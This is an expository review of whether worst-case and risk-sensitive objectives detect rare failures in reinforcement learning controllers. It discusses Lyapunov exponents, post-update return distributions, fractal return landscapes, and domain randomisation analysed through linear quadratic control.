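# Whether worst-case and risk-sensitive objectives detect rare instability in reinforcement learning policies

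## How can a controller with a high average score be unstable?

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. An engineer supplies a system to control, usually a simulated one, and a rule that scores what happens. A training program then adjusts the controller until high-scoring behaviour becomes common. The method is useful for machines such as walking robots and hovering helicopters, whose dynamics make it hard to design a good controller by hand.

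At each time step, the controlled system is in some *state*. For a walking robot, the state is the angles and speeds of its joints and the tilt of its torso. The controller responds with an *action*, here a set of motor torques. The system then moves to a new state, and the scoring rule assigns a number, the *reward*, for example for forward speed. This cycle repeats until the robot falls or time runs out, and one such run is an *episode*. The *policy* is the rule that maps the controller's observations to actions. Today it is usually a neural network whose behaviour depends on its parameters θ, a long list of numbers that training adjusts.

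An episode's score is its *return*, the sum of the rewards collected during it. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) gives the usual discounted form, G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Two episodes of the same policy seldom give the same return, so training maximises the *expected return*, which is the mean return over all the episodes the policy might produce, weighted by their probability.

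A controller can fail occasionally and still have a high average score. Suppose policy A returns 1,000 in 999 of every 1,000 episodes and 0 in the other, while policy B returns 985 every time. A's mean is 999 and B's is 985, so a ranking by expected return puts A first. Most people would still prefer B if a return of 0 meant that a robot had fallen on someone.

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, make a similar point with a breakfast robot. One policy cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise. Another cooks a plainer breakfast every day and has the same expected return. A 15% failure rate is easy to notice, but a failure rate of one in a thousand is much harder. Flageat and colleagues say that evaluations commonly use around 200 episodes. In a batch of that size, policy A has no failures about 82% of the time and so scores a perfect 1,000.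 *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argued that standard evaluation is therefore highly inefficient at detecting rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety.

I think it is partly right to defend the average by blaming the reward instead. The designer chose to score the toppled episode at 0. Had the score been −14,000, the two means would tie at 985, and any harsher penalty would put B ahead. But designers rarely know how large the penalty for a fall should be, and a penalty of any size has no effect on a training run or test in which no fall occurs.

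### Three conditions that share a name

Engineers would call policy A unstable. They also use the word for two other conditions, which policy A may or may not have.

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) gives a formal version of the *rare loss of control* already described, taken from earlier work by Geibel and Wysotzki. Some states are marked as error states, in which the episode ends with damage. The risk of a state under a given policy is the probability that an episode starting there ends in an error state. If policy A falls in every episode where it scores zero, its risk averaged over starting states is 0.001. This definition doesn't cover failures that leave the episode running. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, that gets stuck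 in a position where it earns almost no reward and sometimes frees itself later.

*State sensitivity* is a property of the closed loop, the dynamical system that the policy and environment form by acting on each other. In a sensitive loop, a tiny change in state grows over time. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) gives a simple example in which the state is a position between −1 and 1. At each step, the policy multiplies the position by θ to get the next position, with walls at −1 and 1, and the cost is the position's distance from 0. With θ = 1.1, a start at exactly 0 stays there and has zero cost, but a start one millionth away moves 10% farther from 0 at each step and reaches a wall after 145 steps. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted cost from that second start is about 26, compared with 100 from the worst possible start.

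A policy has *parameter sensitivity* when a tiny change to its parameters θ sharply changes its behaviour. To measure this, Rahn and colleagues take a trained policy, apply one more training update computed from a random batch of data, and record the return. They then go back to the original policy and repeat with another batch. The resulting returns form the *post-update return distribution*, which can be wide even when the policy and the dynamics are both deterministic. Policies with similar mean returns can differ greatly in how often a single update causes a large drop in return. The more recent *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) also finds this effect in policies trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm. It reports a standard deviation of post-update returns of 106 on a four-legged simulated robot (Ant) and 799 on a two-legged one (Walker2D).

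A policy's measured sensitivity to parameter changes also depends on the measure used. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) uses the size of random parameter change at which half of 64 perturbed copies no longer solve the task. It compares PPO with evolution strategies, which train by perturbing the parameters at random and moving towards the copies that score well. By this measure, policies trained with evolution strategies tolerate changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as those trained with PPO, depending on the cut-offs.

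This matters even for a finished policy. Training has to stop at some point, and the deployed policy is whichever one the last update happened to produce. People also change parameters after training, when they fine-tune a policy for a new machine or round its numbers to fit a smaller chip.

### Together and apart

State sensitivity can occur without any loss of control. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) trained Dreamer V3, an algorithm that improves its policy inside a learned model of the environment, to balance a pole on a moving cart. Trajectories that began almost identically drew apart but kept circling within a region of high reward. The controller therefore performed well even though the cart's exact position was unpredictable far ahead.

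A policy can also lose control on rare occasions without being sensitive to small changes in state. It can damp every small disturbance and still lose control of the robot in the one gust in a thousand that exceeds what the motors can resist. Measuring how small perturbations grow would not reveal this problem.

Rahn and colleagues found cases in which a small change to a policy's parameters led to a loss of control. They compared successful and failing episodes from policies one update away from the same original policy. In nearly every pair, the two robots collected reward at almost the same rate until one suddenly misstepped and fell or got stuck. These failures came from the updated policies, however. The original may walk without fault from the same starting position every time, so a test that only reruns it would miss them.

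Wang and colleagues prove a theorem for deterministic policies that links how sensitive trajectories are to the state with how sensitive the return is to the policy's parameters. Nearby trajectories separate exponentially at a rate λ, the maximal Lyapunov exponent, while discounting shrinks the weight of later steps at the rate −log γ. If separation is slower than discounting, the change in return stays proportionate to the change in parameters. If separation is faster, the theorem bounds the change in return only by a constant times the parameter change raised to the power −log γ / λ, which is below 1. For the toy system with θ = 1.1 and γ = 0.99, the power is about 0.105, so making the parameter change a million times smaller shrinks the bound only about fourfold. The return as a function of θ can then be so jagged that it has no slope for training to follow. The theorem gives only a lower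 limit on smoothness, so it allows this jaggedness in control loops where trajectories separate quickly but doesn't prove that every such loop has it.

Discounting can also hide instability in the toy system. At θ = 0.999 every displacement shrinks toward 0, while at θ = 1.001 every displacement grows. A system that starts at 0.01 therefore settles at 0 in the first case and reaches the wall after about 4,600 steps in the second. Yet at γ = 0.99 the discounted cost rises only from 0.91 to 1.11, because nearly all the weight falls on the first few hundred steps, before the displacement has changed much.

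"Unstable" can also describe a training run whose learning curve jumps about, but this fourth sense is best set aside because a learning curve plots the scores of a succession of different policies. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) separates variability during training, within one run or between runs, from variability across repeated episodes of one fixed policy. In applied work, *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) also reports the reliability of training separately from the risk of the trained policy. The two are related, since parameter sensitivity is one cause of a jagged curve, but a training run with a smooth curve of average scores can still produce a final policy that falls once in a thousand episodes.

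### What differs between one episode and the next

A deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator, started from the same state, gives the same return for ever. Something has to vary before there is a return distribution at all, and a claim about rare failures means little until its author says what. The candidates are:

- The starting state. Simulators commonly place the robot in a reference pose plus a small random offset.
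- Random dynamics. Gusts, slipping feet and motors that deliver a little more or less than the commanded torque all mean that the same action in the same state can lead to different next states.
- Sensor noise. The policy receives a slightly wrong reading while the true state stays as it was.
- Simulator parameters, such as mass or friction. They stay fixed within an episode and change between episodes.
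- Policy parameters, changed by a random training update or by random noise.

Flageat and colleagues give a similar list, but they list action noise separately and add reward noise. Reward noise can mislead training, but in a finished policy it only makes the score noisier and doesn't change the behaviour.

The source of noise can change which of two algorithms gives the steadier policy. In their 2023 experiments, Flageat and colleagues added one kind of noise at a time, used the same noise in training and testing, and ran each final policy for 256 episodes. They measured spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of a return from the median return. On Ant, the spread under action noise was 119 for policies from soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards randomness in actions as well as return, and 108 for those from TD3, which trains deterministic policies. Under sensor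 noise, the spread was 56 for SAC and 144 for TD3. Without added noise, both were below 2.

Jabs and colleagues (2026) distinguish environmental randomness, which affects the episodes of a fixed policy, from algorithmic randomness, which affects which policy training produces. They also note that each affects the other during training, because noisy episodes supply the data for the next update and that update determines which states the policy visits next.

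### Training on a quantity and measuring it afterwards

Three kinds of quantity can summarise these distributions. An *average-case objective* is the expected return over a stated distribution of conditions. A *worst-case objective* is the lowest expected return over a stated set of conditions or disturbances. A *tail-risk measure* is computed from the lowest returns in the distribution. One example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean return of the worst fraction of episodes.

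Any of these quantities can be used for training or evaluation. A training program can adjust the policy to raise the quantity, or an evaluator can compute it for a policy trained on a different objective. Chan and colleagues use CVaR for evaluation and note that other researchers have built it into training. Farhi proposes to train on the probability that the return reaches a chosen threshold, which would also serve as a test. Raising the threshold from 980 to 990 leaves policy A's pass rate at 99.9% but drops policy B's from 100% to 0%.

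Flageat and colleagues recommend a measure for the second job only. It is the mean return minus α times the spread, measured by the median absolute deviation, and the user picks α after training according to how much they value steadiness. This is sensible for burnt breakfasts, but it fails on policy A. More than half of A's returns are exactly 1,000, so the median absolute deviation is 0 and A scores 999 at every value of α. The interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) is also 0. Chan and colleagues warn that this range cuts off the tails, so they report CVaR beside it. Statisticians like these robust measures because a few outliers can't disturb them, but here the outliers are the failures we want to detect. The standard deviation is affected by them. It is about 31.6 for A, and using it as the spread ranks B above A once α exceeds 0.44.

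Training and evaluation also differ in how many episodes they can run per policy. Flageat and colleagues built a variant of evolution strategies that trains for steadiness, estimating the mean and standard deviation of each candidate policy from 32 episodes. For a policy like A, about 97% of such batches contain no failure, and in those batches the standard deviation is 0. An evaluator judging one finished policy can run a hundred thousand episodes, but finding the failure does not remove it. Training can also raise an estimate without improving the quantity being estimated, so a good value of the estimate used in training is weaker evidence than the same value from fresh episodes.

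## What instability has been found in trained policies that score well?

State sensitivity and parameter sensitivity, both described above, are common in high-scoring policies, especially those for simulated walking robots. Researchers measure state sensitivity with Lyapunov exponents and parameter sensitivity with the returns a policy earns after an update. Neither measurement is a failure rate, and much of the disagreement is about how well each predicts failure.

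### Measuring how fast trajectories separate

Take a deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator and run it twice, from starting states s₀ and ŝ₀ that lie a tiny distance apart. The maximal Lyapunov exponent λ₁ is the average exponential rate at which the gap between the two runs grows:

λ₁ = lim (t→∞) lim (ŝ₀→s₀) (1/t) ln( |sₜ − ŝₜ| / |s₀ − ŝ₀| )

Young and Pugeault count t in environment steps and use the natural logarithm, so an exponent of 0.169 means that the gap grows by about 18% per step (e^0.169 ≈ 1.18).

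A system with N state variables has N exponents. The dynamics stretch and squash a small ball of starting states into an ellipsoid, and each exponent is the growth rate of one axis. λ₁ is the growth rate of the fastest-growing axis, and the sum of all the exponents is the growth rate of the ellipsoid's volume. For example, with two exponents of 0.1 and −0.3, 50 steps stretch a small disc 148-fold in one direction but shrink its area to less than a ten-thousandth of its original value.

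Young and Pugeault sort control loops by the signs of these two numbers. A loop is *stable* if λ₁ is negative, because neighbouring runs then converge. It is *chaotic* if λ₁ is positive and the sum is negative, in which case neighbouring runs separate exponentially but stay inside a bounded region called a chaotic attractor. It is *unstable* if both are positive.

In the toy system with θ = 1.1, a run that starts at exactly 0 is labelled "unstable" even though the walls keep the state between −1 and 1. Its only exponent is ln 1.1, about 0.095, so the sum of exponents is also positive. A run that starts anywhere else ends at a wall, where neighbouring runs land on exactly the same point and the gap between them vanishes. The exponent can therefore depend on the starting state, which is one reason to average over several starting states.

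Young and Pugeault estimate the exponents with a procedure published by Benettin and colleagues in 1980. The program makes one copy of the system for each state variable and displaces the copy by 0.0001 along that variable's axis. It runs the original and the copies forward ten steps and records how much each displacement has stretched. It then resets the displacements to a tiny length, at right angles to each other (Gram–Schmidt orthonormalisation), and repeats the process. Without this reset, the displacements would all gradually turn towards the direction of fastest growth, and any that reached the size of the robot's whole range of motion would stop growing. After 100 rounds, or 1,000 steps, the average logarithm of the stretching per step gives the exponents. Young and Pugeault did this from 20 starting states per policy.

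### Seven tasks and three algorithms

A 2024 study trained policies with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, using three random seeds each, on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems. Three of the tasks are simple: moving a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. In the other four, a two-legged Walker has to stand, walk or run, and a Cheetah has to run. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and gives a reward of at most 1 per step, so a perfect score is 1,000.

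All three algorithms produced chaotic loops on the Walker and Cheetah tasks. On the simple tasks, SAC and TD3 gave stable loops, while Dreamer V3 gave weakly chaotic ones. A controller that took no actions had an exponent of 0 everywhere, so Young and Pugeault conclude that the trained policies themselves influence stability. That seems right, but the baseline is a weak comparison for walking, because a Walker without motor torque presumably falls and stays down.

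One demonstration uses a SAC policy that walks well. Changing only the starting angle of the torso, by 0.0005 degrees in either direction, made the runs clearly diverge after about 50 steps and produced substantially different total rewards. In a second test, the total reward jumped irregularly between good and bad as the size of a single small nudge varied. This shows that bad starts can lie right beside good ones. The test doesn't estimate how often a robot would encounter a bad start, since it covers only one policy and one direction of nudge.

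The highest Lyapunov exponent listed is Dreamer V3's on Walker Stand, at 0.169 per step. At that rate, a gap of 0.0001 between two states grows to about 1 in ln(10,000) / 0.169 ≈ 55 steps of a 1,000-step episode. Measuring the state ten times more precisely delays that point by only 14 steps, so better sensors hardly help. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) expresses the same limit as the *Lyapunov time*, 1/λ₁, which is the time an error in the estimated state takes to grow by a factor of e. Here it is about six steps.

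Young and Pugeault argue that a policy can stand almost perfectly and still be this sensitive because rewards often constrain only part of the state. The cart-pole tasks reward holding the system at a fixed position, so a good policy has to cancel every displacement. A reward for walking may depend only on the torso's height, angle and speed, which lets the legs drift from one pattern to another. This fits the SAC and TD3 results, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Dreamer V3 was trained on the same cart-pole rewards and its loops were still chaotic.

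### Penalising divergence

Young and Pugeault added a penalty to Dreamer V3's training objective to constrain directions in state space that the reward may leave unconstrained. From each state, the algorithm's learned model of the environment simulates three possible futures, and the penalty is the variance between them. This variance is only a proxy for the Lyapunov exponent, because the simulated futures differ through randomness in the model rather than a controlled displacement of the starting state.

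Each arrow in the table goes from ordinary Dreamer V3 to the penalised version. The last column is calculated from the exponents and does not account for how growth slows once a gap becomes large.

| Task | Mean reward | Exponent λ₁ | Steps for a gap to grow from 0.0001 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 870 → 881 | 0.033 → −0.028 | 283 → never |
| Cartpole Balance | 979 → 971 | 0.025 → 0.023 | 370 → 399 |
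| Cartpole Swingup | 781 → 866 | 0.015 → 0.024 | 618 → 392 |
| Walker Stand | 973 → 962 | 0.169 → 0.065 | 55 → 141 |
| Walker Walk | 949 → 951 | 0.161 → 0.141 | 57 → 66 |
| Walker Run | 646 → 698 | 0.135 → 0.111 | 68 → 83 |
| Cheetah Run | 738 → 675 | 0.034 → 0.028 | 273 → 325 |

The exponent fell on six tasks, but only Pointmass became stable. The large drop in the exponent on Walker Stand came with a loss of about 1% of the reward. The penalty delayed the separation by only eight or nine steps on Walker Walk, and the exponent rose on Cartpole Swingup.

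Young and Pugeault also added random noise to every observation and compared rewards on six of the tasks. The penalised policies did better than ordinary Dreamer V3 on four tasks and about as well on Walker Stand and Cheetah Run. The task with the largest drop in exponent therefore showed no clear gain under noise, while Cartpole Swingup showed a gain even though its exponent rose. This mismatch could be chance, since there were only three seeds per task, but it is still hard to read these results as evidence that lowering the exponent made the policies more robust.

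*GIFT*, the follow-up by Young and Pugeault (2026), has stronger results. They started from a finished policy, ran it from 128 starting states and kept the trajectory with the highest reward. They then continued training, replacing the task reward with one that depends only on how closely the robot follows that trajectory in every observed variable. They tried this on SAC and PPO policies for the Walker and for a Humanoid, again with three seeds, and estimated exponents from 100 starting states with a different numerical method.

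Before fine-tuning, the SAC policies looked chaotic, with exponents of 0.192 on Humanoid Walk and 0.206 on Humanoid Run. Fine-tuning reduced the Humanoid Walk exponent to 0.0034, at which a gap of 0.0001 would grow to only about 0.003 by the end of an episode. The reward rose from 920 to 940, so a Humanoid can evidently walk well without amplifying small disturbances as much as the original policy did.

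For PPO, the largest reduction in the exponent was roughly threefold, not about an order of magnitude as the paper claims. On Walker Walk, the exponent rose from 0.046 to 0.053, a change within the uncertainty ranges. The reward fell from 961 to 904, which is more than those ranges can account for.

### Chaos without loss of control

*GIFT* also contains the most direct evidence that chaos can make a robot fall. Young and Pugeault report that the original SAC policies on the Humanoid often fell over because of their unstable dynamics. They illustrate this with two runs from the same position, in which the SAC policy falls and the fine-tuned one stays upright. Rewards on the Humanoid tasks rose by 9% on average after fine-tuning, but most of that came from Humanoid Run, where the uncertainty across seeds is larger than the improvement.

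High reward and stability do not always occur together. The Dreamer V3 cart-pole policies mentioned earlier scored 979 out of 1,000 with a positive exponent. Young and Pugeault also computed an exponent for the sequence of rewards, treating it as a one-dimensional trajectory. On the simple tasks this exponent was negative for all three algorithms, so the rewards converged even where the states drifted apart. PPO on Humanoid Walk had an exponent of only 0.012 but a reward of 28, which means the policy hardly walks, though it behaves fairly predictably.

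A walking robot can move chaotically and still be safe if its attractor contains no fallen states, because an operator needs to know only that it will stay upright, not which foot will be forward in ten minutes. Young and Pugeault set a stricter standard, arguing that chaos is unsafe even when the reward is steady because nobody can predict what the system will do in the long run. Showing that an attractor contains no fallen states is difficult, though, because a chaotic trajectory keeps visiting new combinations of joint angles and speeds. A run of 1,000 steps without a fall is therefore weak evidence about the next million.

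A rare fall would usually not show up in the exponents. If a policy falls from one starting state in a thousand, a sample of 20 starting states has only a 2% chance of including such a state. Both papers then summarise the exponents by an interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the values. *GIFT* reports its rewards the same way, so a robot that fell in one episode out of five could have the same interquartile mean reward as one that never fell.

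Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, found evidence that training can also remove chaos. They studied policies with an internal memory on mazes and simple video games. They nudged the combined state of policy and environment and tracked the gap between the nudged and original runs for 1,000 steps. In trained policies the Lyapunov exponents clustered below zero, and the memory settled into a repeating loop. Networks with random parameters had positive exponents. However, the set-up favours convergence. The environment returns to its starting state at the end of each episode while the memory carries on, so every reset removes the environment's part of the gap, which doesn't happen with robots that walk without interruption.

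### When the return becomes jagged

By the theorem of Wang and colleagues described earlier, the return can be a fractal function of θ, which stays rough at every magnification, when λ₁ exceeds −log γ. This threshold is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99, and all seven exponents of ordinary Dreamer V3 are above it. After fine-tuning with *GIFT*, five of the six SAC exponents are below it.

A rough calculation shows where the exponent in the theorem's bound comes from. An initial difference δ grows to order 1 after about T = ln(1/δ) / λ₁ steps. After that, the two runs have little in common, so their rewards can differ by any amount the task allows. Discounting gives this later part a share γ^T of the total weight, which equals δ raised to the power −log γ / λ₁. With the value of λ₁ for Walker Stand, that share is 58% for a difference of 0.0001 and still 33% for a difference ten thousand times smaller.

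Instability shows up in the return only if the two runs also earn different rewards. Wang and colleagues note that a constant cost gives a smooth return however chaotic the dynamics are. Dreamer V3 comes close to this exception on Cartpole Balance, where its policy wanders inside a region of nearly uniform reward.

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues drew random parameters and added noise of varying size. For a smooth function, the variance of the return grows with the square of the noise, so a log-log plot of the two has a slope of 2. The slope for a pendulum was 1.98. For an acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaos, the estimated smoothness power was 0.43, compared with 1 for a smooth function. The return was also rough for a simulated hopper. These networks were untrained, however, so the experiments support the theory but don't show that good policies lie in rough regions. *Improving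 Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) describes the exponent as typically positive in many continuous-control environments and plots rough returns for several simulated robots.

Strictly, the fractal exists only for endless episodes. Wang and colleagues point out that the return is smooth when the horizon is finite and the dynamics are differentiable. Over 1,000 steps, though, the slopes can be so steep that the distinction has little practical value. Policies still improve during training, and *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) suggests that this is because random actions blur the return, much as heat diffusion blurs a sharp temperature pattern. Engineers usually switch this randomness off when they deploy a policy, which also removes the blurring.

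Returns can change sharply between nearby states even without chaos. In *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart by repeatedly fitting a neural network to the returns that followed each action. They computed those returns with the simulator's exact equations, which ruled out errors from a learned model. The policy from round 18 balanced the pole from every starting state they tried, but performance collapsed in round 19. When they plotted the true returns at 10,000 closely spaced pole angles, the values jumped between neighbouring angles, although nothing in the calculation was random.

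The jumps appeared even for a policy that always pushes the cart to the left. That policy soon drops the pole, so its jumps may only mark angles at which the episode ends one step sooner. Whatever the cause, the network could only learn an average over the jumps. Wissmann and colleagues retrained the network on the same data with 100 different seeds and got policies of widely varying quality. Neither training error nor validation error indicated which policies would work.

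### One update away from a fall

The theory allows the return to change sharply with small changes to a good policy. Rahn and colleagues (2023) measured how sharply it changes in the directions that training takes. They collected 600 policies, from ten points in each of 20 training runs for each of SAC, TD3 and PPO. They applied 1,000 separate single updates to each policy and ran every updated policy once, for 1,000 steps, from a fixed starting state.

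To measure the low end of this distribution, they defined the *left-tail probability*, the probability that a return is at least 0 but less than half the mode. They estimated the mode, or most common return, from a histogram with 100 bins. If the mode is 5,000, the left-tail probability is the fraction of updated policies that return at least 0 but less than 2,500. The mode is a better reference than the mean because the failures lower the mean.

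For many policies this probability was above zero, and it reached roughly 10%, meaning that about one update in ten cut the usual return by more than half. In one pair of SAC policies with similar returns on a one-legged hopper, the policy with the heavy tail had a curved gait that was sometimes faster, while the steadier one hopped upright. A sample of 1,000 updates would usually miss drops that occur much less than once in a thousand updates, so an estimate of zero doesn't rule them out.

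The sudden missteps described earlier come from the same experiments. For each of four simulated robots, Rahn and colleagues randomly chose ten TD3 policies whose left-tail probability was above zero and compared a successful run with a failing one. In nearly all the pairs, the two runs matched until the misstep, so monitoring the reward would have given no warning. Because the sample included only fragile policies, the comparison shows how these policies fail but not how common they are.

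The effect is probably not limited to one starting state or one kind of training. Rahn and colleagues also found long tails when they started TD3 policies from other states encountered during training. When they trained new networks to imitate TD3 policies, these had similar left-tail probabilities on average. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) independently found good and bad imitating policies very close together in parameter space, with rewards that varied by more than half of the maximum. The imitation error minimised in training was much smoother, so it could look good even while the robot's behaviour fluctuated.

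Replications from 2026 found similar instability. For PPO on the same four robots, with ten seeds each, Jabs and colleagues found post-update standard deviations of 265 on HalfCheetah and 234 on Hopper, in addition to the figures for Ant and Walker2D given earlier. The critic, the part of the training program that predicts returns, tracked these changes poorly on Walker2D, the robot with the widest spread, where the correlation was only 0.20. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test that briefly raised the learning rate during training on HalfCheetah. PPO collapsed and never recovered, whereas SAC and TD3, which had comparable returns before the disturbance, carried on. This experiment concerns the training run more than any finished policy, but it also shows that algorithms with similar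 scores can differ in how well they tolerate a bad update.

The direction of a parameter change seems to matter as well as its size. According to *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024), Sullivan and colleagues found in 2022 that the return around PPO policies has cliffs. Along the direction of a training update, the return rises for small steps and then drops sharply, but these cliffs seem to be absent in random directions. Tests that add random noise to the parameters could therefore make a policy look safer than it is for someone who plans to fine-tune it. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* uses such a test, and records the point at which half of the altered copies fail, a failure rate far higher than one in a hundred. Random noise still has some use, since Rahn and colleagues saw clear differences in spread between policies when they used it as a second measure.

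Sensitivity to parameter changes is partly connected to sensitivity to physical disturbances, so it can matter even for a policy that will never be updated. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates a theorem by Lee and Yoon (2025) that if a policy's return stays nearly flat under small parameter changes, it also holds up under small disturbances to the actions. The theorem assumes a particular form of stochastic policy, and it does not rule out that a policy sensitive to parameter changes can still withstand disturbances to its actions.

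Rahn and colleagues also found that the rough neighbourhoods are avoidable. They took pairs of TD3 policies from the same training run, with similar returns but different left-tail probabilities, and blended their parameters in varying proportions. As the blend shifted towards the steadier policy, the neighbourhood went from rough to smooth and the return did not collapse, even when the policies were more than 100,000 updates apart. Blends of policies from different runs often collapsed. A fragile policy can therefore be changed into a steadier one without passing through policies that score badly. Ordinary training does not favour this change, because the expected return barely changes along the path, but Rahn and colleagues could steer TD3 towards smoother neighbourhoods by rejecting updates that lowered the CVaR of the post-update returns.

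## Does training across varied simulators expose unstable control?

Domain randomisation trains one policy across many versions of a simulator that differ in physical parameters. Engineers use it because they know a real machine's mass, friction and motor strength only roughly, and a policy tuned to one simulator may depend on details that the machine doesn't share. Tobin and colleagues introduced the method in 2017. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a dominant approach to moving policies from simulation to real robots.

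Training repeats four steps:

1. The engineer chooses which parameters to vary and a range for each, such as a floor friction between 0.4 and 1.2.
2. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a value for every chosen parameter and keeps it until the episode ends.
3. The policy controls the resulting simulator, usually without access to the drawn values.
4. After a batch of episodes, the program adjusts the policy to raise the mean return over the batch.

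The objective is still an average, the expected return over the drawn simulators, so a walking policy that falls on the most slippery 1% of floors can, like policy A earlier, score higher than a cautious one that never falls. The danger is greater here because a real floor stays slippery from one episode to the next, so a robot that works on such a floor falls in every episode rather than one in a hundred.

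### A case in which the average detects instability

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a textbook control problem in which such averages have exact formulas. The next state is a linear function of the current state x and the action u, plus random noise w:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

The matrices A and B describe the machine. Each step has a quadratic cost, xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalises the squared distance from a target state of 0 and the squared effort, with weights Q and R. Cost is negative reward, so lower is better. A pendulum that stays close to upright fits this description well.

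When A and B are known, the best controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix K, the *gain*, so that u = Kx. The closed loop then multiplies the state by A + BK at each step and adds noise. K stabilises the system if the spectral radius ρ, the largest absolute eigenvalue of A + BK, is below 1. In the long run, the gap between two runs with the same noise grows or shrinks by a factor of ρ per step, so the maximal Lyapunov exponent is ln ρ. State sensitivity and loss of control therefore occur together in a linear loop, whereas in a walking robot one can occur without the other.

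In randomised LQR, the goal is to find one gain that minimises the mean cost over a distribution of systems (A, B), where each system's cost is its average cost per step over an endless run. Fujinami and colleagues note that the mean is infinite if there is a positive probability of drawing a system that the gain fails to stabilise. Even if the gain fails on only one system in a million, good performance on the rest can't offset the infinite cost. A finite mean therefore requires the gain to stabilise a sampled system with probability one.

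### What a finite episode hides

Simulated episodes end, and then the cost of an unstable system is only a large number. Take a closed loop with a single state variable, x′ = ρx + noise of variance 1, starting from rest. After t steps the mean squared state is

1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + … + ρ²⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ = (1 − ρ²ᵗ) / (1 − ρ²)

For ρ = 0.9 this levels off at about 5.3, while for ρ = 1.02 it grows without bound. The table gives its average over episodes of different lengths. In the mixed case, a gain produces ρ = 0.9 in 99% of systems and ρ = 1.02 in the other 1%. The last column is for a more cautious gain that produces ρ = 0.92 in every system.

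| Steps | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1.02 | 99% / 1% mixture | ρ = 0.92 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.2 | 14 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 4.8 | 55 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 303 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 200 | 5.2 | 8,750 | 93 | 6.3 |
| 500 | 5.2 | 508 million | 5.1 million | 6.4 |
| endless | 5.3 | infinite | infinite | 6.5 |

At 50 steps, the unstable systems raise the average by only 10%. Training on this average would select the gain that loses control of 1% of systems over the gain that stabilises every system. The ranking reverses at 70 steps. If only one system in a thousand had ρ = 1.02, the ranking would reverse at about 140 steps, because exponential growth soon outweighs rarity. Slower growth delays the reversal, which comes at about 190 steps with ρ = 1.002 in 1% of systems.

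Lengthening the episode is therefore a good remedy in linear problems, but only because squared error can grow without limit. In most robot tasks, rewards are bounded. A fallen robot earns no reward for the rest of the episode, however long that is, so falling in 1% of simulators reduces the average return by at most about 1% of what is attainable. The designer can add a large penalty for falling, but this has the difficulties described earlier.

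### Randomisation against two alternatives

Fujinami and colleagues compared domain randomisation with two other ways of using an uncertain model. In their set-up, an engineer runs N experiments, applying random actions to an unknown linear system, and fits A and B by least squares. The likely errors of the fit define an ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the true system with high probability.

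Certainty equivalence computes the best gain for the estimate without using the ellipsoid. Domain randomisation minimises the mean cost over systems drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid. Robust control, a worst-case method, minimises the largest excess cost over systems in the ellipsoid. A gain's excess cost on a system is its cost on that system minus the cost of the system's own best gain.

The table shows bounds on each method's excess cost on the true system. The burn-in is the number of experiments after which the bound holds, omitting terms that all three methods share.

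| Method | Leading term of excess cost | Burn-in grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(HF⁻¹) / N | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
| Domain randomisation | tr(HF⁻¹) / N | ‖P‖¹¹ τ¹⁶ |
| Robust control | d ‖HF⁻¹‖ / N | the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² |

Here d is the number of unknown parameters, F measures how much information an experiment gives about them, and H measures how steeply the cost rises with errors in estimating them. P is large for systems with a high control cost, and τ is the larger of 1 and the size of B. (One passage of the paper gives τ an exponent of 12, but the formal result has 16.) The radius r describes how far the system can vary before a gain designed for one nearby system fails on another.

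All three excess costs shrink in proportion to 1/N. The trace bound adds up the contributions of errors in every direction, whereas the robust-control bound treats every direction as if it contributed as much as the worst one. If errors in three parameters contributed 10, 1 and 1, the trace bound would be proportional to 12 and the robust-control bound to 30. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved in 2021 that no method can beat the trace rate. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that robust control really is less efficient when data is plentiful, but they haven't proved it.

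Robust control can need much less burn-in data than domain randomisation or certainty equivalence. Domain randomisation has the longest proven burn-in of the three, but in tests on a system with three state variables, run with 500 random seeds, both it and robust control stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. Domain randomisation then converged faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence.

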